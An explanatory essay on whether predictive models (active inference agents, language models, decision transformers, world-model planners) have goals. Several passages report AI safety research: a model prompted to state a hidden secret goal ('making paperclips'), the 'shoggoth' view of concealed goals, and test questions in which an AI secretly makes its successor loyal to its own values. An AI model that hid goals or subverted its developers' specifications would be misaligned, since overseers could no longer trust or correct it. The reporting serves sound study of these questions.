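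Their main evidence is how researchers build the models. A standard model has separate matrices, or tables of numbers. Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and matrix B gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. Matrix C contains the prior preferences. The agent updates A and B as it explores, but C usually stays fixed. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent whose C favours red in a world where everything is blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. If C were a belief about what the agent was going to see, it would have changed, so C resembles the shopper's list, while A and B resemble the detective's.

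Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston claim in their 2022 textbook that active inference replaces the notion of value with that of prior belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here means only a probability distribution. Whether a distribution should change to fit the world depends on how the agent uses it, and the agent uses C as a standard for choosing actions.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), which separates beliefs from preferences, uses the standard softmax formula to connect utilities with prior preferences. The formula makes C(o), the prior preference for outcome o, proportional to exp(u(o)), where u(o) is the utility of o. If the utility of food is about 2.2 higher than that of no food, C gives food a probability of 0.9, and if it is about 1.4 lower, C gives food 0.2. Any finite utilities for food and no food can therefore be written as probabilities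 that keep the same ranking.

Supporters of active inference can fairly claim that it changes behaviour as well as terminology. In the corridor, a robot with ordinary utilities would take the certain food, whereas the active inference robot goes left. Seth and colleagues also stress that exploration follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to add curiosity as a separate reward. The difference is smaller than it sounds, however, because the designers still choose how strongly C favours food, and that choice decides whether the robot gives up certain food for information.

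Learning could be a more important difference. If preferences are prior beliefs, an agent should be able to learn them from experience as it learns its other beliefs, and Van de Cruys and colleagues count this among the theory's advantages. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that do this by coming to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate the result with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random in its only restaurant. By chance he gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he enjoys it, orders it more, and ends up eating it for the rest of his life.

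In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. People don't learn what they like this way, since one bite can be enough to put someone off a dish. Junker and colleagues conclude that either the agent updates C in the same way as its beliefs and comes to want whatever it expects, or C has its own learning rule and the agent has desires separate from its beliefs.

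This seems right as a criticism of the claim that active inference does without desires. The simulations also suggest how a predictor could acquire a goal. The agents acquired a preference for obstacles by counting what they observed. Their designers hadn't specified this preference, but had included a rule that turns frequent observations into preferred ones. Without that rule, the agents would have used the same counts only to predict what they would observe.

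### Does anything that persists have desires?

Friston argues more generally, from what he calls the free energy principle, that any system that survives as a distinct thing will appear to predict its surroundings and to minimise free energy, a quantity that sets an upper limit on surprise. Some supporters conclude that desires, goals and rewards do not really exist, a view known as the desert landscape.

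Junker and colleagues reply that the conclusion doesn't follow if the principle is only that systems behave as if they minimised free energy. A rock, a drop of oil and a person could all fit that description while working in completely different ways, and the person could still have desires. Klein argues similarly in *Predictive Processing* (2020) that describing a phenomenon with exact mathematics doesn't show that one has found its mechanism.

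*Active Inference* also rejects the desert landscape, arguing that agents with prior preferences do have something like desires. But its approach makes it hard to show that such an agent departs from the theory. If an agent does something unexpected, *Active Inference* attributes this to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, never to the rule for making decisions. If the corridor robot goes right, it may prefer no food, or it may believe that the food is on the right. Both explanations fit unless there is independent evidence about its beliefs or preferences.

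Preferences can also affect beliefs. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* describes an agent that has preferences about what it believes and balances them against a cost for moving away from its earlier beliefs. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for food on the right and assigns a utility of 1 to believing the food is there. If utility and cost are weighted equally and no new evidence arrives, the best compromise raises the probability to about 0.40. The robot's forecast is then wishful thinking, and someone who used it to find food would be worse off.

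### An agent with no preferences

Active inference can also keep its rule for choosing actions without having preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) compares active inference with and without preferences. An agent that minimises free energy ends up with a model that fits its environment, and if it has preferences, it also seeks the observations it prefers.

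In the corridor, a robot with no preferences gives food and no food a probability of 0.5 each. Going left then scores about 0.37 and going right about 0.19, so the robot goes right. The outcome is less certain on the right, so the robot has more to learn there. If someone swapped the two sides, and the robot's model reflected the swap, it would go left.

This behaviour is goal-directed, even though C ranks food and no food equally. The robot still has a ranking, but it is now in the rule that scores its actions, because the formula for expected free energy gives better scores to actions that provide information. The robot therefore resembles Velleman's agents, who act because they want to understand. The table of probabilities by itself contains no such rule. If the robot already knew for certain that there was food on the left and none on the right, it would learn nothing from either action.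 Both would score about 0.69, and it would have no reason to choose one over the other.

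## Next-token predictors that act by imitation

A next-token predictor can act without any rule that scores its actions. Suppose an engineer logs the trips of ten robots in the corridor, each of which goes left 60 per cent of the time, and trains a model to predict the logs. The model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" a probability of 0.4. So far this is only a forecast. To turn it into behaviour, a program samples from it, which means drawing one of the two words at random with those probabilities, and sends the word to a motor. The new robot finds food with probability

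0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

which is exactly how often the logged robots found it. Nothing in the model or the program ranks food above no food. If the logged robots had gone right 60 per cent of the time, the same training would have produced a robot that finds food only 48 per cent of the time.

The effect of a sampled token depends on what people have connected the model to. The text "e4" is a move if a chess program plays it. A line of code that deletes a file is a command if a computer runs it, and a sentence is a message if somebody receives it. The model does the same calculation whether or not anything happens to its output.

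This robot's behaviour isn't goal-directed, because if the food moves to the right, the robot still goes left six times in ten. Imitation can do better if the logs also record what the robots were responding to. Suppose a light marks the side where food is more likely, and the logged robots went towards the light 95 per cent of the time. A new robot that acts by predicting their moves from the light will also go towards it, so it will change direction when the food and the light move together. It finds food about 87 per cent of the time, and its behaviour is goal-directed as long as the light is reliable. It resembles Millikan's chicks, which find food by running to the hen's call. The logged robots' preference for food shaped the data, and the new robot copies the resulting behaviour without ranking anything itself.

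### Why brains don't work this way

When a language model in training observes that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on AI that would learn as brains do, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He argues that nothing similar happens in a brain. A person listening to someone else predicts sounds, but to speak she has to send commands to her larynx and mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate the sounds into those commands.

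People copy each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model, by contrast, imitates text without any wish to imitate.

James's ideomotor theory and active inference, two apparent counterexamples, both allow an expected sensation to start a movement, but neither turns a prediction of someone else's words directly into speech. On James's theory, a person first has to learn which of her own movements produce the sensation, and in active inference, the prediction that moves her arm is about her own muscles and joints. A language model needs no such translation because the token it predicts is the token it outputs. Byrnes seems right about this difference, but it doesn't establish his further claim that human imitation always ultimately comes from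 reward, which someone who accepts James's theory could reject.

Byrnes also thinks that imitation explains most of what language models can do. If a model's output is part of a skilful plan, he claims, the explanation is 99 per cent that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for the chance that a model outputs a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

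| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

Learning to predict text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten between the first figure and the last, or about 95 per cent. That share depends on counting in powers of ten. A mathematician would mostly notice the improvement from the later stages, which raise the model's success rate from one in a thousand attempts to three in ten.

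Byrnes adds that models don't always generalise as people would, and that his claim could stop being true if developers use much more reinforcement learning. He repeated the claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). A commenter there objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence about where capabilities come from may not hold for long.

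### Playing better than the players in the data

An imitator that samples from its forecast unchanged can't be better than the people it imitates, but one that adjusts the forecast first may be. Programs often make this adjustment with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the corridor robot's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperatures close to zero it almost always goes left.

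Lowering the temperature makes the most common action more common, whether it is good or bad. At a very low temperature, the robot finds food 90 per cent of the time, although none of the logged robots did better than 62 per cent. But if the logged robots had mostly gone right, they would have found food 48 per cent of the time, while a low-temperature imitator would have gone right almost every time and found food only 20 per cent of the time.

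*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) tested this idea in chess. The researchers took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained several small language models to predict the text of the games, one character at a time. Each model's training data included only games between players below a certain rating. The models had no board or rules to refer to, so they had to learn from the text alone which moves were legal. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

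At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not do better than its players. The ratings aren't fully comparable, because the models earned theirs against Stockfish and most of the players earned theirs against people. But the researchers first rated Stockfish on Lichess itself, and the difference in opponents is unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred points.

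Zhang and colleagues explain the result as a kind of majority vote. Suppose there are two players, and every position has ten legal moves, one of which is best. The first player always finds the best move in openings but moves at random in endgames, and the second does the opposite. If half the positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55 per cent of the time. A model trained on both players' games, without labels showing who made each move, gives the best move a probability of 0.55 in every position and each of the other moves 0.05. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it also plays the best move 55 per cent of the time. If it always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

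At a temperature of 1, such a model can't beat the best player, because its average result is the average of the players' results. At a low temperature it can, if the players make different mistakes. The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its players' mistakes didn't differ enough. In positions common enough to compare, the players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups, so there was less error to average out.

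Stockfish's estimates support this explanation. In games that the 1000-rated model played at a temperature of 0.001, its moves gave it an estimated 39.95 per cent chance of winning on average. Moves sampled at a temperature of 1 in the same positions would have given it 37.8 per cent. The difference was small in most positions and more than 5 percentage points in a few, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding occasional blunders.

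The researchers used Stockfish's estimates only to measure the improvement, not to choose moves. The model picked the move that the players in its training games would most probably have made. Those players wanted to win, so good moves were common in their games, and the model could play well without preferring a win to a loss. The games included their results, and the model's internal states partly distinguished winning positions from losing ones, so it may well have been able to forecast who would win. But the sampling program did not use such forecasts to select moves. The researchers claim only that low temperatures remove errors, not that their models can find solutions that no human expert could.

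### Who has the goal?

Predicting text often depends on working out what its author or characters want. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a passage. The model's representation of those goals then affects what it writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what she says. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus called such models simulators, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues compared chatbots to actors playing a role.

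Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, develop this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference that hurts her chances. They argue that to write this, the model had to represent what both characters wanted and believed.

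They see a chatbot as another such character, which they call the Assistant. A developer can turn a base model into a crude chatbot by having it continue a helpful assistant's side of a dialogue with a user. Post-training then mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant's character. They think it is reasonable to say that the Assistant, like David, has goals, but are more cautious about saying this of the language model itself.

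There are several views about whether a model that plays characters also has goals of its own. On the operating system view, the model only works out what the characters would do, so every goal belongs to a character. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that AI researchers often draw wearing a smiling mask, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant character to serve them. An intermediate view is that the model develops a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, if developers trained a chatbot to keep users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character a user found most engaging. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

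A character in a log can affect things outside the log if a computer runs the commands it writes. There is then a real pattern of behaviour to explain, and the character's goal may be the best explanation of it. One might object that a character can't really have goals, since Hamlet's wish to avenge his father exists only in the play. But Hamlet differs from such a character because he can't affect anything outside the play.

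That goal is harder to attribute to the base model. A model trained on logs of robots seeking food and robots avoiding it can continue either kind of log, moving towards the food or away from it with the same parameters. If both goals belonged to the model, it would have opposite preferences about the same outcomes. It seems more accurate to say that the model represents both goals, and that the goal of the character it is continuing guides what it writes.

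Marks and colleagues also report a test that bears on whether the model has preferences. They wrote text in which a user offers a chatbot one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. One task was something Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes doing, such as working out the probability of a dice roll, and the other was something it strongly dislikes, such as writing a program to help poison a city's water. Across 50 versions, they compared the probabilities that the base and post-trained models gave to heads and tails. The base model usually gave each about 50 per cent. The post-trained model gave a substantially higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, even though it was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's.

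This shows that post-training changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But it is weak evidence that the base model has no preferences, because the tasks were ones that the post-trained Claude likes or dislikes, and there is no particular reason to expect the base model to share those tastes.

### Learning from stories about AI

If a chatbot is a character, its goals may come from what people have written about AI. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips". The researchers think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, which comes from a well-known example of an AI that takes over the world.

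Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such writing affects how models behave. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text:

- an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text;
- a filtered model, trained on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI;
- a model trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly;
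- a model trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving well.

The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI that has to design its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers counted the second kind of choice as misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intended.

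They had generated documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, and kept the other 1,503 for testing whether any effect carried over to new situations. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
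| Added documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Memorising what the AI did in thousands of very similar stories could explain the model's drop from 45 to 9 per cent, but is unlikely to fully explain the drop from 40 to 6 per cent on the other questions. The model may have learned something more general, such as that an AI assistant picks the option that sounds responsible.

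The documents about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about good behaviour. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary model, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models come to behave as their training documents describe.

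All this can happen in a model that only predicts text and has no preference for good behaviour. The invented documents changed its forecast of what an AI assistant would do, and when the prompt says that the model is an AI assistant, that forecast becomes its answer. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps, which their models were too small to do well. They also acknowledge that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs with different random starting points.

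### Base models used as agents

Base models are hard to test on tasks with many steps because they haven't learned to follow instructions. *APTBench* (2025) reports that they struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges, so it tests their potential as agents with static questions.

A year later, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to test base models on complete tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They presented each task as an unfinished log of alternating thoughts, computer commands and results. The model continued the log with a thought and a command, and a program ran the command and added the real result. This repeated for up to 30 steps.

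One of the tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Using one standard set of tools, six base models solved between 7 and 38 per cent of the problems on an average attempt. The best, MiMo-V2.5-Base, solved the same 82 problems on each of its eight attempts, so its successes weren't just luck. The base models also solved some problems that involved using a computer's command line or searching documents.

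The base models had some help. The first three steps of each log came from a model that had learned to follow instructions. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution, but the steps could point to the right files. If a base model tried to submit its work without changing anything, or kept repeating a command, the program gave it one hint. The problems also come from public projects, so some of the solutions may have been in the training text.

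The researchers also measured something close to goal-directed behaviour, namely how often a model made another valid change to its code after a test failed. They compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions:

| | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Tested its code | 86% | 97% | 77% | nearly 100% |
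| Changed its code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

The base models usually tested their code, but they responded to a failure with another valid change less than a third of the time. The post-trained models made another valid change about twice as often. The base models seem to have learned the steps programmers typically take better than they learned to keep going until the program works. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the post-trained models used the ordinary version of the tools, without the borrowed steps. But it gives some support to Byrnes's view that post-training mostly strengthens behaviour the model could already imitate, at least for Qwen3.5, though the post-trained MiMo-V2.5 succeeded almost twice as often as its base model.

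Qin and colleagues then tested a model of their own at different stages of training. It solved 10 per cent of the problems before developers had deliberately included any logs of agents at work, and 27 per cent after a stage that added such logs and also taught it to handle longer texts. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives further evidence that the logs matter. It reports that a version of the model trained without examples of tool use did much worse than a rival base model on most agent tests after both had the same fine-tuning, and that adding such examples narrowed the gap substantially.

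Some of the logs used to train that model came from its developers' own reinforcement learning runs. A base model trained only to predict text can therefore learn from records of agents that were trained with rewards. A ranking that shaped those agents then also shapes the behaviour that the base model imitates, even though nobody rewarded the base model itself.

### Situations the data doesn't cover

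Two models can predict the original logs equally well but act differently when a gate, which none of the logged robots met, now blocks the left side of the corridor. One model may have learned from the logs only to go towards the light, so it drives into the gate. The other may have learned that these robots want food and act to get it, so it predicts that they would open the gate, and opens it.

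More varied logs, with doors, ladders and detours, would favour the second model, because a single assumption about what the robots want would predict their behaviour in all of these situations. But this model has to compute which action leads to food, so it represents food as better than no food from the robots' point of view. It therefore contains a ranking, although the ranking is part of its forecast of other agents. This makes it plausible that an imitator can pursue goals in at least some new situations, and that it does so using a ranking learned from others.

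Byrnes doubts that imitation can go far beyond its data. He asks us to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without anyone to copy. He thinks today's language models could not do anything comparable. They would need to keep learning from their own discoveries, which would require a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, mistakes would accumulate. If they kept what worked, they would be selecting ideas by their consequences, and the influence of the original human text would fade.

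A commenter replied that humans do invent things, so a perfect imitation of humans would too. On this view, the sealed box shows only that current models are imperfect imitators. Byrnes answered with the narrower claim that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe learns the subject, at least not well enough to learn a completely different one that isn't in its data. Even if it read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, he thinks, it would learn the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a new field.

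The same commenter had already suggested that notes might be enough. People who could remember only the last hour, but knew how to read and write, might still invent things by keeping very careful notes. A language model could do the same, and its choices about which ideas to keep would imitate those of people, who care about more than success. This seems a good reply to the claim that imitation could never work in the box, but nobody has shown that a model can invent things this way. The commenter also thought that developers who built something able to fill the box would probably make it ruthless by accident, through reinforcement learning.

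A related worry is which goals an imitator would pursue in new situations. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that chatbots are roughly characters, but points out that the training text contains no real examples of a superintelligent AI. If further training made Claude superintelligent, the model would have to extrapolate how such a character would behave, and the extrapolated character might not care about the things people would care about if they became much more intelligent.

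One commenter replied that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to imitation, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. Another replied that the change would be gradual, so the motivations that earlier training had strengthened would mostly persist. That is plausible if each new situation is close to earlier ones. But the two models in the corridor behaved the same way on every trip until they reached the gate, so someone who had watched only those trips could not have known which motivation would persist.

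## Adding a goal to a predictive model from outside

Someone who doesn't want to rely on whatever goals a model has picked up from the data it imitates can specify a goal from outside and use the model only for its predictions. A single word can be enough to specify the goal.

### Asking which way the successful robots went

The model trained on the corridor logs gives "left" a probability of 0.6. Suppose someone asks it a different question: if a robot found food, which way did it probably go? By Bayes' rule,

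P(left | food) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87.

A new robot that goes left with this probability finds food about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for plain imitation and 90 per cent for always going left. For robots that found no food, the same model gives "left" a probability of only 0.16, and a new robot that goes left with that probability finds food 31 per cent of the time. Changing the condition from "food" to "no food" therefore reverses the robot's behaviour, even though the model stays the same.

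A programmer can add the goal of finding food in several ways. She can train the model only on trips that ended in food. She can also write each trip's result at the start of its log, train the model on all the logs, and begin each new log with "food". Or she can have the model generate imaginary trips, discard those without food, and copy the first move of one of the rest.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that acting on the exact answer can't lower the success rate. With a single choice, this is because conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by its success rate and then rescales, so actions that succeed more often than average become more likely. The relative improvement is then the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their average. In the corridor, the average is 0.62 and the variance is about 0.118, so the success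 rate rises by 31 per cent, to 0.81.

The same formula shows when conditioning achieves little. In one of Russo's examples, a player pulls two levers equally often. One lever succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. Conditioning on success raises the player's success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, while always pulling the better lever would raise it to 50.5. If every logged robot had gone right, conditioning on food would still send the new robot right, because no logged robot would have found food on the left. Russo's guarantee also applies to exact probabilities, so a network trained on limited data may do worse.

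### Decision Transformers and their successors

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made conditioning into a general method for control. The method trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on logs that repeat three items: the return (the total reward still to come), the situation and the action. To run the model, someone enters the return they want as a target. The model predicts an action, the program carries it out and lowers the target by any reward received, and the cycle repeats.

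In their simplest example, an agent has to cross a network of points and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The researchers trained the model on random walks, which were not directed at any goal. When they asked for the highest possible return at each point, the model produced the shortest paths.

They also tested the method on simulated walking robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, a model that imitated all the logs averaged 46.4, and CQL, a leading reinforcement learning method for fixed data, averaged 63.9. The Decision Transformer's advantage over imitation was largest when the logs mixed good and bad attempts. On four Atari games, it roughly matched CQL on three but scored 15 against CQL's 104 on Qbert. The researchers found that imitating only the best data could work about as well when data was plentiful,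 so much of the benefit may come from ignoring bad attempts.

Later systems put other information in the condition. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), some use demonstrations of the task or a description of a future state. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence used a two-word label to train a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a separate network learned from these marks to predict how many steps remained before success. If an action improved the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold, the researchers put "Advantage: positive" before it in the training data, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, its input includes "Advantage: positive".

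On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, this method more than doubled the number of tasks that the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. The company ran these tests itself, and people had also corrected the robot during some of its practice, so the labels don't account for all of the improvement. But the model that moves the arms learned throughout by predicting actions. The ranking came from the people who marked the attempts, and when the robot makes coffee, only the word "positive" is still supplied from outside the model. *ALIGN* (2026), an example of continuing research on such labels, predicts the label directly instead of computing a score and applying a threshold.

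### Writing rewards as probabilities

Conditioning on food works because there are only two results. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to condition on rewards of any size, an approach called control as inference. Levine writes that a model of situations and actions alone "has no notion of rewards or costs", so he adds an imaginary event, called optimality, to each step. The event happens with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step and must be zero or negative so that the probability doesn't exceed 1. The program then assumes that the event happened at every step and works out which actions were probably taken.

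Suppose there are three equally common routes with total rewards of −1, −2 and −3, and chance plays no part in where they lead. Conditioning on optimality gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the best route's probability to almost 100 per cent.

As with the prior preferences of active inference, the ranking is now written as a probability. This is useful in practice because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, every new technique for approximating probabilities becomes a possible way of choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists several methods built on this idea, including some that guide language models while they generate text. However, probability theory does not require the added event to favour high rewards. Someone could define it with exp(−r) for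 positive rewards, and the same calculation would favour the worst route.

### When the successful were only lucky

Suppose the model is trained on records of people choosing between a safe option that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Asked for a payment of 10, the model will always choose the gamble, because everyone who received 10 had gambled. The gamble pays only 1 on average, whereas asking for 5 would have produced 5 every time.

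Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that more data doesn't help. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages a loss of 2.5 overall. A model asked for a reward of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, however much data it is trained on. This problem rarely appeared in earlier tests because chance played little part in them.

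They traced the problem to conditioning, which can change the probabilities the model assigns to chance events. Among the logged robots that went left and found food, the chance of finding food on the left is 100 per cent, but for a new robot it is 90 per cent. They proved that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the real probabilities unchanged. Their solution, ESPER, sorts the logs into groups that don't reveal how chance events turned out, and labels each log with its group's average return. In the example with the safe option and the gamble, ESPER would label the safe option 5 and the gamble 1, so a request for 5 would lead to the safe option. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary conditioning on returns scored 0.57, where 1 is the best possible score.

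This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning never lowers the success rate, because choosing the gamble maximises the chance of getting 10. It is a mistake only for someone who cares about the average payment. Russo shows how to define success so that a higher success rate means a higher average payment. Each payment of 5 counts as a success with probability one half, and each payment of 10 counts as a certain success. The safe option then succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the gamble 10 per cent. If people had chosen each equally often, conditioning on success would make the safe option five times as likely as the gamble and raise the average payment from 3 to about 4.3.

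Control as inference can also favour lucky outcomes. Applying it to the same choice requires subtracting 10 from every payment so that none is positive. The safe option is then worth −5 and gives optimality a probability of exp(−5), or about 0.007. The gamble gives it a probability of about 0.1, so the model chooses the gamble about 94 per cent of the time. If all the payments are first divided by ten, the model becomes slightly more likely to choose the safe option than the gamble. Levine's remedy is to keep the probability of each outcome given an action fixed during the calculation and let only the choice of actions change, so that the agent can't assume it will be lucky.

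In both versions the model correctly described the people who had done well. The trouble came from using that description as advice.

### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A different mistake occurs when a model copies someone who knew more than it does. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model then learns from logs that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

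The model predicts the logs as well as possible. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty. If the model chooses the box instead, it picks at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because opening a box led to a prize in every log, but half the time the box contains the frog.

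The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which means something done to the world from outside. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not. When the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there should be updated in proportion to

P(prize in 1) × P(expert opens 1 | prize in 1).

When the model opens box 1, the second factor has to be dropped, because the choice didn't depend on where the prize was. The probability therefore stays at one half until the box is open.

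Ortega and colleagues also tried this with five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that doesn't know which is best starts with a probability of 0.2 for each. Suppose it happens to play machine 3, which pays nothing:

| Probability that machine 3 is best | Counting its choice as the expert's | Treating its choice as an intervention |
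|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Without the correction, the model ends up more confident in a machine that has just failed. In the researchers' sample runs of 20 plays, two of the three uncorrected runs settled mostly on the wrong machine, while all three corrected runs were mostly playing the best one by the end.

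Choosing a goal can cause the same mistake. Suppose a model learns from the diaries of climbers who saw a weather forecast but didn't record it. If someone asks it to continue a diary in which the climber reaches the summit, that outcome is evidence of good weather, so the model predicts an early start with a light bag, even though the person asking has learned nothing new about the weather.

Training the correction into a network is harder. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choices while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what she would have done at each point. Logs of an expert's past actions can't replace her, because they no longer apply once the model acts differently from the expert. Amin and colleagues used similar human corrections in π∗0.6, but mainly to fix large mistakes. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the model can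 observe most of what the expert knew.

A robot that wanted the frog would need the same correction, so none of this concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Turning a predictor into a competent agent may therefore take more than adding a ranking, because the system also has to keep track of which events are its own doing.

### Searching a world model for a plan

Planning handles chance more simply. The program uses a world model's predictions to pick the action with the highest expected utility. It would value the safe option at 5 and the gamble at 1, and in the corridor it would always go left. It also doesn't need examples of success, as long as the model has learned what each action does.

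Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A cost module, separate from the world model, scores how bad each predicted result would be. The designers fix part of the cost, and another part learns to estimate future costs. An actor module then searches for actions with the lowest predicted cost. Because the cost module ranks the results, the world model can learn from video of events that nobody intended.

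In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a system based partly on LeCun's ideas. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each video and having the model predict a compressed description of the hidden parts. Because it doesn't predict every pixel, it can ignore details such as the position of each blade of grass. They then trained a second network, on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, to predict how the description would change after each movement. The videos had no labels for reward or success.

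The user gives the system a picture of the result they want. The system searches for movements whose predicted result is close to the picture, makes a move, then looks again and replans. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, although the researchers had collected no training data there. For the longer tasks, people supplied intermediate pictures, so the system didn't plan every stage itself.

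Someone can reverse the goal by swapping the picture, but the picture doesn't fully determine how the program ranks predicted results. A photograph of a cup on a shelf also shows the light in the room and whatever else is on the shelf. The program measures how far each predicted result is from the photograph, and the predictor's learned description of images determines which differences count. If that description contains little information about a cup's colour, the robot may treat a red cup and a blue one as equally good. The predictor therefore affects what the robot pursues, even though nobody trained it to prefer anything.

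The Dreamer systems instead train a policy inside a world model, where it learns from predicted events which actions lead to reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that one version was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples, a task that takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Blocking different training signals showed that the system learned mostly from predicting its observations and less from predicting reward.

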